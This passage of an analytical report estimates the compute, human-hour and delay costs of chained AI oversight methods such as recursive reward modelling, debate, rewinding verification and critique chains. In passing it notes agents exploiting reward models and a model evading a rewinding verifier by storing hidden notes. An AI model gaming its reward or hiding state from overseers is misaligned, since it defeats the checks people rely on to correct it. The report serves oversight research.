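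Better engineering can lower the cost. Dücker and colleagues built a grader that opens the files itself and judges about half the rubric in one session, so it doesn't re-inspect the same spreadsheet for every criterion. With a cheap model, it was as accurate as the best existing grader at a fifth of the cost.

### Helper models in recursive reward modelling

So far each generation has had one overseer. In recursive reward modelling, the compute also depends on how many helper agents the developer has to train.

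Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To judge the novel, the user needs help summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, following the development of the characters and assessing the flow of the prose. Suppose each of these four jobs requires its own helper model, and judging each helper's work requires four simpler helpers. Generation 6 then needs 4 helpers directly below it, 16 below those, and 1,364 in total over five levels.

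These helpers would be smaller than the final agent. If h is the number of helpers per model and each costs 1/g as much to train as the model it helps to judge, the tree costs

1 + h/g + (h/g)² + … + (h/g)⁵

times the final training run. With four helpers and g = 3, as in the earlier examples, the total is about 14 times the final run. With two helpers it is 2.7 times. The cost levels off in a deep tree if h is smaller than g, but if h is larger, every further level costs more than the one above it.

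If one general model can do all the helper jobs at a given level, h is 1 and the tree becomes a chain. Five helper models are then enough for generation 6, and the total is 1.5 times the final run, the same as for any chain with separate intermediate generations.

Leike and colleagues describe the basic procedure with a single agent at each step and are open to using copies of one model throughout. They do not estimate the compute, and the number of helper agents can differ between their examples. Evaluating a novel takes several kinds of help, whereas a single reviewing agent checks a scientific research agent's experiments, its writing and the novelty of its results. They also think that most educated people could do the helper jobs for the novel. If so, people could judge those helpers unaided, and the tree of helpers would end after one level.

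The number of jobs could still become large, because Leike and colleagues require the evaluation to cover every aspect of the work. An agent may develop in undesirable ways on any aspect left unassessed. But more jobs don't necessarily require more models. The 2,464 criteria in Dücker and colleagues' banking tasks fall into nine types of check, such as recalculating a figure or inspecting the layout, and one model carried out all nine. With a separately trained helper for each type, h would have been 9 at the first level alone. For models as general as today's, one training run per level is therefore the more plausible assumption.

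The helpers also use compute whenever they assist with a judgement. The reward model limits this compute because the user and the helpers judge only a sample of the agent's work. However, in early experiments that Leike and colleagues cite, agents learned to exploit reward models that no longer received new feedback. The helpers therefore have to keep judging new samples throughout training, and the developer has to include those calls in k.

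### Debate and proof-like oversight

All these methods assume that the overseer, or at least its helpers, can look at all of the work. Researchers have also borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak checker can verify a long computation by questioning whoever carried it out. The checker is supposed to do very little work, but the developer also has to run the models that answer its questions.

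*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that answers individual questions. In its simplest protocol, one model writes out every step of its work, an opposing model points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the work is. If the work takes T steps, an honest debater on either side needs time at most proportional to T × log T, whereas earlier theory had allowed honest debaters unlimited computation.

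The guarantee does not give a value for k because it leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. In a more realistic version, human raters sometimes disagree, and the judge has to estimate how many would accept the disputed step. The number of judgements then grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in the raters' answers can affect the final result. For K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 samples, or about 20 million judgements of a single step. A tighter analysis would presumably reduce this a great deal, but even a constant number of judgements may still be too large to be practical.

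Debate also requires compute to run an opposing model. If that model has to repeat most of the work to find a mistake, debate roughly doubles the compute for each answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the opponent running after training, when no human is judging, and trust an answer only if the opponent raises no objection. Every answer then requires the extra compute, as it does with a tree of calls without distillation. Their method also requires reasoning that people could check in full given enough time.

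When an argument has too many parts for the honest debater to check, the extra compute grows with the argument's depth. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. One debater, Alice, says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so an opponent who picks one of those papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie.

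Whether a paper supports the claim may itself depend on 99 further sources, and so on. With six levels, a full search would cover 99⁶ items, or about 940 billion. If the opponent instead chooses one item at random on each level, it finds a false one with a probability of at least 1 in 4⁶, so the models have to repeat the debate thousands of times. In general, the compute grows as ρᵈ, where d is the depth and ρ, here 4, measures how easily a few errors could overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can beat this rate if it treats human judgement purely as a black box. If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error would change the result, and the rules let the opponent win by pointing this out.

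This depth is that of a single argument and has no fixed relation to the number of generations. But if each generation's work required one more level of argument than the last, the compute for oversight would quadruple at every step while the compute for training tripled, so the overhead factor would rise with each generation.

Debate also needs one of the two models to be honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how a judge can instead question a single untrusted model if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the individual judgements are wrong. A false result then requires many wrong judgements, so the judge can find one with spot checks.

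*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a version of this approach that needs less compute. It works because a developer can save an AI model's state and restore it later. The verifier asks the model about one part of its work, rewinds it to the saved state and asks about another part. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its later answers to fit. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

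In the experiment, the individual judgements came from a small image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation took a majority vote over many such guesses, from 2⁸ (256) up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier needed a median of about 76 guesses at every size. Suppose that a false result requires more than a share ε of the guesses to be wrong. The chance that t random checks miss all the wrong ones is then at most

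(1 − ε)ᵗ.

Here ε was about 0.31, and around 76 checks reduce the chance to below one in a trillion. If ε were only 0.01, the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks.

Fewer checks did not always save time, because the protocol itself adds work. Verifying was faster than doing the whole computation directly only at about seven million guesses or more. At the largest size, verifying took 0.12 times as long as the direct computation, but the model that had to prove its answer took about 59 times as long. The developer has to run both, so the overhead factor for the complete procedure was about 59.

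The factor of 59 is probably far too high for realistic uses. Guan and colleagues computed all the guesses in advance, so looking each one up took only a fraction of a nanosecond, and the proof required much more compute than the lookups. If every judgement required a call to a large model, those calls would account for nearly all of the compute with or without a proof, and the factor could approach 1. The verifier would also start saving compute at much smaller computation sizes.

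The experiment also left out some work that a real system would have to do. For a more irregular computation, the verifier would have to process the full description beforehand, although it could reuse the result each time the same computation ran on new inputs. Guan and colleagues also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the model, but a large model would have to copy its state before every question. A simple majority vote doesn't really need a proof, since the verifier could estimate the result on its own by sampling about 76 guesses. The method would be most useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment didn't include any computations of this kind.

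## Measuring human time and delay along the chain

A developer has to track human hours and calendar time separately from compute. More chips let the developer grade more answers at once, but they do not add reviewer hours or remove the wait when one stage of training depends on the results of an earlier one. As with compute, only the hours and delay beyond the unaligned baseline count toward the alignment tax.

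### Hours needed once, at every step, and for harder work

Writing the raters' instructions and building their software takes a fixed number of hours, A, for the whole chain. Rating a fresh sample of each new generation's answers takes roughly the same number of hours, B, at every step. Other work takes longer as the models move on to harder tasks. Suppose it takes D hours at the first step and r times as many at each step as at the one before. Over n steps, people then work

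A + n × B + D × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) hours.

Suppose A is 10,000 hours, B is 5,000 and D is 1,000. If r = 2, the six steps take 10,000 + 30,000 + 63,000 = 103,000 hours, and D, which started out smallest, accounts for more than half of the total. If r = 3, D's share alone grows to 364,000 hours. Generation 6 accounts for 243,000 of them, enough to keep about 120 people busy for a year. A developer might be able to afford these specialists, because the cost of training also triples with each generation, but may not be able to find that many.

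Whether people have to do their work once or repeatedly depends on how the developer uses it. Labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers. Ratings of a model's own answers are harder to reuse, according to *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the wiki Arbital. Another model will give different answers, and even the same model's answers change during training, so people have to keep supplying new ratings. Developers can train an evaluator, such as a reward model, to predict the ratings, or they can ask people only about the cases from which the model would learn most. Both methods reduce B, but people still have to supply some new ratings as training continues.

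In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 amplification experiment, the expert was a program that only had to split questions and combine answers, and an imitator learned to take over this work. A full training run used from 6,000 expert queries (for the puzzle about variables) to 24,000 (for the one about shortest paths), while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of labelled examples. If a person needed a minute for each query or label, 24,000 queries would take 400 hours and 10 million labels would take about 167,000 hours.

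The number of queries is much smaller because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. Still, the expert could not do all the work in advance, because the imitator has to predict how the expert will react to the model's answers. Those answers change as the model improves, so the imitator needed new examples throughout training.

The same few rules for splitting a question worked for puzzles of every size, so harder puzzles did not require a cleverer expert. This may not be true of real work. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries. If a lawyer who has learned to split up contracts for generation 1 must find new ways to split up the work of generation 5, the human hours needed will also depend on the number of steps.

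### What people can judge without reading the whole book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a similar approach with real people and a real task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words.

A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Each summary was roughly a fifth to a tenth as long as the text it covered, so three rounds of summarising summaries were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. Human labellers either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two. In both cases they considered only the text the model had to summarise at that step, which was either a passage of the book or a few earlier summaries.

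Without this method, somebody would have to read the entire book before writing or judging a summary. Wu and colleagues estimate that each data point would then cost over 50 times as much. A longer book needs more levels of summaries, but each label takes about as long as before. This helps keep r in the formula above close to 1 as the task grows.

Choosing between two summaries took the labellers a third of the time they needed to write one. On passages from the beginnings of books, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 choices did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and needed only about two thirds as much of the labellers' time. With half as much data the two approaches were about equally good, so choices become more valuable once a model can already write a decent summary, which makes them well suited to the later generations of a chain.

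The savings came with a loss of quality. On 40 popular books from 2020, the best model's summaries were much worse than human ones on average, though just over 5% of them received 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also got. Mistakes in the lower summaries carried over into the higher ones, and anyone who saw only a passage would have missed some of them. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, the model took a request for the heroine's hand to be a marriage proposal, but the wider context showed that somebody was asking her to dance.

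To measure this loss, Wu and colleagues had to return to the expensive method and assign two people to read each of the 40 books. A developer would presumably want similar checks on a small sample at every step of a chain. Such checks are possible for novels because people can read a whole novel if they have to, but there would be no equivalent for work that nobody can judge, however long they spend on it.

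### Critiques of critiques

A person who cannot judge an answer directly might still be able to judge other people's criticism of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 in each of five subjects.

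In a study by Wen and colleagues, two people first answered a question and explained their reasoning. A critic then read both answers and gave a verdict on the right answer. At the next level, someone read two such critiques and the original answers, then gave a new verdict. The study added a third level in two subjects.

| Stage | Accuracy, mathematics | Minutes, mathematics | Accuracy, English | Minutes, English | Total work, in answers |
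|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 14.6 | 49.1% | 18.4 | 1 |
| Critique | 82.5% | 14.6 | 58.1% | 17.0 | 3 |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 15.5 | 60.9% | 15.8 | 5 |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 14.1 | 67.2% | 14.2 | 7 |

The time each person needs stays about the same or falls, even though later critics have more to read. Total labor rises because a third-level critique depends on six earlier pieces of work, which for a mathematics question means about 103 minutes instead of 15. In general, n levels take about 2n + 1 times the work of a single answer, so six levels take about 13 times as much. The work grows this slowly because both critics at each level read the same earlier material. If each needed a separate pair of answers or critiques, six levels would take 127 times the work.

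Some of the improvement comes from involving more people. To control for this, Wen and colleagues also took a majority vote among seven independent answers, which takes about as much work as one third-level critique. The vote was right on 85.9% of the mathematics questions and 57.0% of the English ones, 8 and 10 percentage points below the critiques. So the critique structure helps, at least on examination questions with one correct option.

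The experiments more relevant to a chain of overseers used AI for the lower levels. A person then writes only the last critique, so the human hours per question no longer depend on the number of levels. Wen and colleagues chose harder questions for these tests. In mathematics, annotators working alone got 43.8% right, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, got 63.3%. Annotators who read two of the model's answers did better than the model, getting 68.8% right in about 25 minutes per question instead of 23.

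Adding levels beyond the first made little difference. Across two models and two subjects, third-level critiques ranged from two questions worse to three questions better, out of 64, than first-level critiques. These differences are too small to show that a person could keep up with ever stronger models by adding levels.

Removing the human entirely mostly failed. Smaller models that criticised their own answers seldom did much better than on their first attempt. Qwen2.5-14B found the correct answer only about 1% of the time when both answers it read were wrong. Today's models are much stronger, so these results mainly show why human time was still necessary a few years ago.

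### Replacing human labor with AI

In mathematics, AI has since taken over a large part of the checking. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a generator that writes proofs and a verifier that scores them, improving the two in alternating rounds. Human experts scored the first proofs. As the proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek ran the verifier several times on each one and used further model calls to confirm that the faults it reported were real. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. This saved human hours but required a number of model calls for each expert judgement replaced, so B falls and the overhead factor k rises.

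Experienced safety researchers are more expensive than annotators, and Anthropic has tested how far AI can replace them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the wider study behind the Sonnet 5 test. The main experiments covered ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), in small open models. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each copy spent up to 48 hours repeatedly proposing a training method, trying it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checking the score.

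For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote up ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, while a researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost around $130, not counting the chips they used for training, and one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But even if a fair comparison made the agents several times as expensive, they would still cost less than the researcher.

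The agents did not seem to need human direction either. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own. But they did need a set of benchmarks, which people had to select and validate. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks become too easy as models improve and have to be adapted to each model. So some of the human work moves from finding solutions to building tests, and this work recurs at every step of the chain.

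Without a benchmark, somebody has to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such decisions. AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Random guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

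In the same test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. General progress in AI has apparently done little to improve this ability, or at least to improve agreement with this group of researchers.

The human judgements used as the standard are not very consistent. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences in pairs and then kept only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and thought that both the researchers and the models could do better with more time. That may be true, but good judgements would then take even more human time.

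For now, a developer can hand over to models much of the work whose results a test can score, but should budget human time for choosing the problems and judging the plans. That time is also the most likely to grow along the chain, because a stronger model may fail in new ways that no benchmark covers yet.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

A developer in a hurry can hire more raters, but can't have them judge answers that the model has yet to write. If an oversight step contains S weeks of serial work and P weeks of work that m teams can share, it takes

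S + P/m weeks.

With S = 2 weeks of serial work and P = 10 weeks of work that can be split among teams, one team needs 12 weeks and ten teams need 3. A hundred teams still need 2.1 weeks, so beyond a certain point only reducing the serial work saves much time.

The critique experiments show the same limit on a small scale. A third-level mathematics critique requires 103 minutes of work in total, which takes at least 59 minutes to complete however many people are available, because each level has to wait for the one below. The book project had a longer sequence, in which Wu and colleagues first trained the model on opening passages only, then added the next level of summaries, and finally moved on to whole books. Labelling the higher levels earlier would have wasted human time because the summaries below them were still bad.

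Ordinary alignment training is already largely serial. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists seven stages that follow one another:

- collecting prompts
- collecting demonstrations
- supervised fine-tuning
- collecting comparisons
- training reward models
- reinforcement learning
- human evaluation.

Most steps in the chain need some debugging and repetition. If each of six steps took nine months, as OpenAI's work on GPT-3 did, the chain would take four and a half years. If the first step took nine months and each of the others took three, as OpenAI's later work did, the chain would take two years. A developer without an oversight scheme also has to go through most of these steps, so the time-to-deployment tax is smaller than either figure. But if later generations need new methods, as Leike warned, the chain may benefit less from reuse than OpenAI did.

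A September 2026 measurement by Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues gives an idea of how much delay oversight can cause. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, they studied AI agents that write new rules for their own behavior. After every turn, the agent had to wait while other models scored its actions. If something was going wrong, the agent could propose a rule, which became permanent only if it passed a test. Where possible, the system replayed earlier sessions to see whether the rule fixed the problem without making anything else worse.

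Across 16 pairs of runs, adding this oversight raised total spending from about $177 to $304, a factor of 1.72. Running time rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 7, mainly because the agents had to wait for their scores, so the increase in spending greatly understates the delay in the slowest runs.

The waiting was useful. The replay tests rejected 383 rules, 211 of which had fixed the original problem but damaged something that used to work. Scoring only at the end of each task would have saved time, but the system needed repeated scores within a task to detect that an agent was stuck.

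The weights of these models stayed fixed, so we cannot directly infer from these results how long overseen training would take. If the same factors applied to a training stage that normally lasts a month, oversight would add between three weeks and six months. In the 2018 amplification experiment, oversight added no time because a parallel worker produced the answers while the model trained. The delay depends on whether the model can do useful work before the overseer finishes.

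Searching for a better training method also takes several rounds, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. For each failure, Chen and colleagues' five agents each tried about 30 methods in sequence, or roughly 150 in total. They could do this within two days because a training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

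If each trial took three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days. Using 50 agents instead of five would cut this to three rounds and nine days, but the agents would have at most two earlier rounds to learn from. Learning from other agents' results seems to help. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's results and 17% when they could not, although each figure comes from a single run.

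### How a delay becomes a gap in capability

If each of the six oversight steps takes three weeks longer than ordinary training, the whole chain takes 18 weeks longer. These delays add up without compounding, but a rival uses the 18 weeks to make model improvements that build on one another.

A common measure of this is effective compute, the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that learns to get the same results from half as many chips has doubled its effective compute. Let G be the factor by which the rival's effective compute grows in a year, and d the length of each delay in years. During one delay the rival pulls ahead by a factor of Gᵈ, and after n delays it is ahead by

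(Gᵈ)ⁿ = Gⁿᵈ.

Suppose that G = 4. A three-week delay then puts the rival ahead by a factor of only 4^(3/52), or about 1.08, but six such delays make the gap 1.6-fold. If the growth exponent doubles, the rival's effective compute grows 4² = 16-fold a year, and the same six delays make the gap 2.6-fold. The growth rates and the three-week delay are illustrative, as are the other figures in the table.

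| Delay per step | Total delay over six steps | Gap if effective compute grows 4-fold a year | Gap if it grows 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 15 days | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 3 weeks | 18 weeks | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 18 months | 8 | 64 |
| 6 months | 3 years | 64 | 4,096 |

The first row uses the 60 hours that Sonnet 5 needed to find its recipe for the early version of Opus 4.8. If a whole oversight step took no longer than that, delay would hardly matter. If each step took several months, delay could easily become the largest part of the alignment tax, unless the developer started with a very long lead.

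The formula assumes that the developer cannot catch up between steps. But the developer's chips and algorithms may improve during a three-week delay. It could then give the next generation 8% more effective compute than planned and lose only the time the last step takes. However, nested oversight works only if no generation is too much stronger than its overseer. A developer that already takes the largest steps it considers safe can't make up for lost time with a larger one, so all six delays count. Starting to prepare generation 4 during the oversight of generation 3 would reduce the gap.

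Recent evidence makes a doubled growth exponent more plausible. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

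Multiplying the growth exponent by 1.3 gives a 1.9-fold gap after 18 weeks, and multiplying it by 3 gives a 4.2-fold gap. This conversion is rough because it assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points to the index, and METR did not measure effective compute directly. METR also cautions that the index may overstate real progress, since it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

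Outsiders would struggle to make a better estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. A developer that relied on public figures to estimate how much delay it could tolerate might therefore have been too optimistic.

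METR is confident that the acceleration does not come from faster growth in training compute and, Infobae reports, attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The same AI could also speed up oversight. If it halved every delay while doubling the growth exponent, the gap would stay at 1.6-fold. If it halved the time for only half of the work in each delay, because people still had to do the rest at their own pace, each delay would shrink from 3 weeks to 2.25 and the gap would grow to about 2.1-fold. The poor results on TASTE suggest that judging research plans is among the parts that would remain slow.

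## Checking whether one generation's lost performance burdens the next

Money spent on overseeing one generation rarely makes the next more expensive, but lost performance might. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warns that performance taxes will compound if they rise much from one generation to the next. In Leike's example, the tax brings the cost of automated alignment work to 11% of development costs. If the tax doubled with each generation after the first, that share would be 21% for generation 2 and 321% for generation 6.

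A growing tax doesn't prove that one generation's lost performance carries over to the next, because the work also gets harder along the chain. To establish that taxes compound, a developer has to show that generation 4, for example, is weaker or more expensive because generation 3 lost performance.

### How much a single generation loses

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), solving reading-comprehension problems that involve some arithmetic (DROP), picking the likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English.

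Mixing GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning reduced the performance losses on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Human raters liked the answers as much as before. The resulting model still trailed GPT-3 on translation, DROP and a later version of SQuAD. Training the largest model this way took under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

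It is hard to say whether these losses would have made InstructGPT a worse overseer. Checking a contract, for example, depends heavily on close reading. But an overseer also needs to stick to its source, and when an answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Newer models still show such losses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a severe alignment tax on tasks such as mathematics and general knowledge after standard fine-tuning, and a smaller one with a modified method.

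Chains of overseers may need models to give answers that a weaker overseer can check, which is more demanding than following instructions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured the performance lost by meeting this demand, using GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before the training.

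Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model as a verifier. The large model, called the prover, had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in one role and incorrect ones in another. The verifier learned to tell them apart, and the cycle repeated for several rounds. By the end, contractors could check the honest solutions as well as they could check solutions from before the training, and far more of the solutions were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%.

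In Leike's terms, this is a tax of roughly 100%. If two attempts at a question were independent, at least one would be right 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so best-of-2 would make up the difference. The real tax is probably higher, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again, and the verifier will sometimes choose the wrong attempt.

Kim and Lee nearly eliminated the loss in accuracy by splitting the job between two models, much as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver is trained only to be correct, and the translator rewrites each solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. With a small open model, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained much as in 2024 got 22.3%. The method avoids most of the loss but uses more inference compute, because two models must write out every answer.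 Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They suspect that the older method did badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

### How a loss could reach the next generation

Generation 4 would normally be a new, larger model pretrained on ordinary text, so it can have capabilities that alignment training removed from generation 3. Generation 3's lost performance can still affect generation 4 through the work generation 3 does for it as an overseer or researcher. In schemes that use distillation, each new model may also perform worse than the amplified system it copies.

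**Worse training signals.** An overseer that has lost performance misses more mistakes and gives more wrong labels, but the student doesn't necessarily copy all of them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple kind of student, a linear model that minimises squared error. With a single overseer and a student that learns the closest fit it can represent,

student's error = A + the part of the overseer's error that the student can represent.

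Here A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out the rest of the overseer's error. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the overseers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

An overseer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much loss the next generation inherits. According to Li and Cai, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine that loss, but some correct labels can. Their proofs don't cover large neural networks. If something similar holds for those networks, each generation may filter out fewer of its overseer's mistakes than the one before, because a more capable student can represent more of them.

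Kirchner and colleagues' experiments suggest that a weaker overseer may do little harm up to a point and then a lot. Training went much the same way whether the verifier had about a sixtieth or a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. They could not rule out that better settings would have helped. The prover's reward also depended on known correct answers, so a poor verifier might do more damage on tasks without them.

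A developer can compensate for a weakened overseer by giving it more inference compute, such as more copies or thinking time. This raises the overhead factor of the step but keeps the loss from carrying over to later steps. A new source of ground truth, such as experiments, formal proofs or a sample of work that people have thoroughly checked, can correct mistakes that no amount of thinking would reveal. Starting from a fresh base model does not help with wrong labels, because the new model learns from them too.

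**Slower research.** If generation 3 does research at 80% of the speed of an unaligned equivalent, a project that would take the equivalent three months takes generation 3 3.75 months. A developer who waits gets generation 4 later but no weaker, since a finished training recipe works equally well however long it took to find. But the loss carries over if the developer keeps to the schedule and uses a poorer recipe, because generation 4 will be a worse researcher when it works on generation 5.

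More inference compute can restore speed for the parts of the research that can be divided among many copies. A fresh base is a less reliable fix, because generation 3 may also have done the research used to build it. Leike warns that if alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very difficult to coordinate.

In their 2018 amplification experiment, Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy on the shuffle puzzle separately for each depth of splitting. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers to get one answer right.

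Such small losses could become large. Suppose the model answers 99% of the simplest questions correctly, and each level above needs two correct answers from the level below. If mistakes were never corrected, accuracy after six levels would be 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%. In the experiment, however, the final models did about as well as models trained on the true answers.

One likely reason is that a single model kept training on all depths at once. It kept making fewer mistakes on easy questions while it learned the harder ones, so the gap between depths was mostly a delay. The program that split the questions could also look up basic facts, and these lookups were always correct, so every level had some ground truth. When the sub-answers contradicted one another, the program returned a question mark, which made at least some mistakes visible.

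A chain of separate models would lose the first of these advantages, because generation 3 stops improving once its training ends. The developer can still train generation 4 for longer on the amplified system's answers, or make it larger. Generation 4's shortfall also matters less if it never oversees alone, since several calls to it may recover the performance that a single call loses.

### Experiments over several rounds

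Researchers have trained several short chains of models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that on chess puzzles, training through models of intermediate size worked better than having a small model train a large one directly, but concluded that this alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), an intermediate model somewhat reduced how much GPT-4o mini picked up a weak teacher's errors, but it still picked up too many.

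Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) made the closest existing measurement of inheritance in *Trust Functions*. They built a chain of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in which each model learned chess moves from the one before. In one version they added a filter, a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity whether its move is right. The student then trained only on the moves the filter rated most likely to be right. For the first teacher, about 95% of these were correct.

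| Teacher of the 14-billion-parameter model | Puzzles solved, no filter | Puzzles solved, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.6-billion-parameter model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model from outside the chain | not tested | 46.1% |
| The 8-billion-parameter model from the chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |

Errors did not compound in either version. With the filter, the chain did better than training on the puzzles' official solutions (40.0%), mainly because the filter selected more useful examples.

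The results also give a rough estimate of how much of a teacher's weakness reaches its student. Of the two teachers, the smallest model solved 6.9% of the puzzles and the chain's 8-billion-parameter model solved 40.1%, a gap of 33 points. Their students differed by about 4 points when both used the filter. If a performance tax passed on at the same rate, about an eighth of it would reach the next generation.

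That estimate may be too optimistic for a real chain. The weaker teacher was a smaller model, and a model that had lost ability through alignment training might make different mistakes. The filter also had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, though about 1,000 were enough to make it usable. A filter trained on chess was hardly better than chance at recognising correct answers to general knowledge questions, so a developer would probably need some trusted answers for each new kind of work.

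Other studies train one model over several rounds. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1% over three rounds, then slipped to 61.0% in the fourth. Performance levelled off without collapsing, and the total cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

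*ReSAIL* (2026) describes a worse outcome. In self-distillation, a model with extra information about a task teaches the same model to do the task without it. With two existing methods, performance could collapse over successive cycles. The teacher also got worse, even when the tasks and the extra information stayed the same, so each cycle passed its loss on to the next through a weaker teacher. A method that preserves the teacher's behavior sustained the gains for three cycles.

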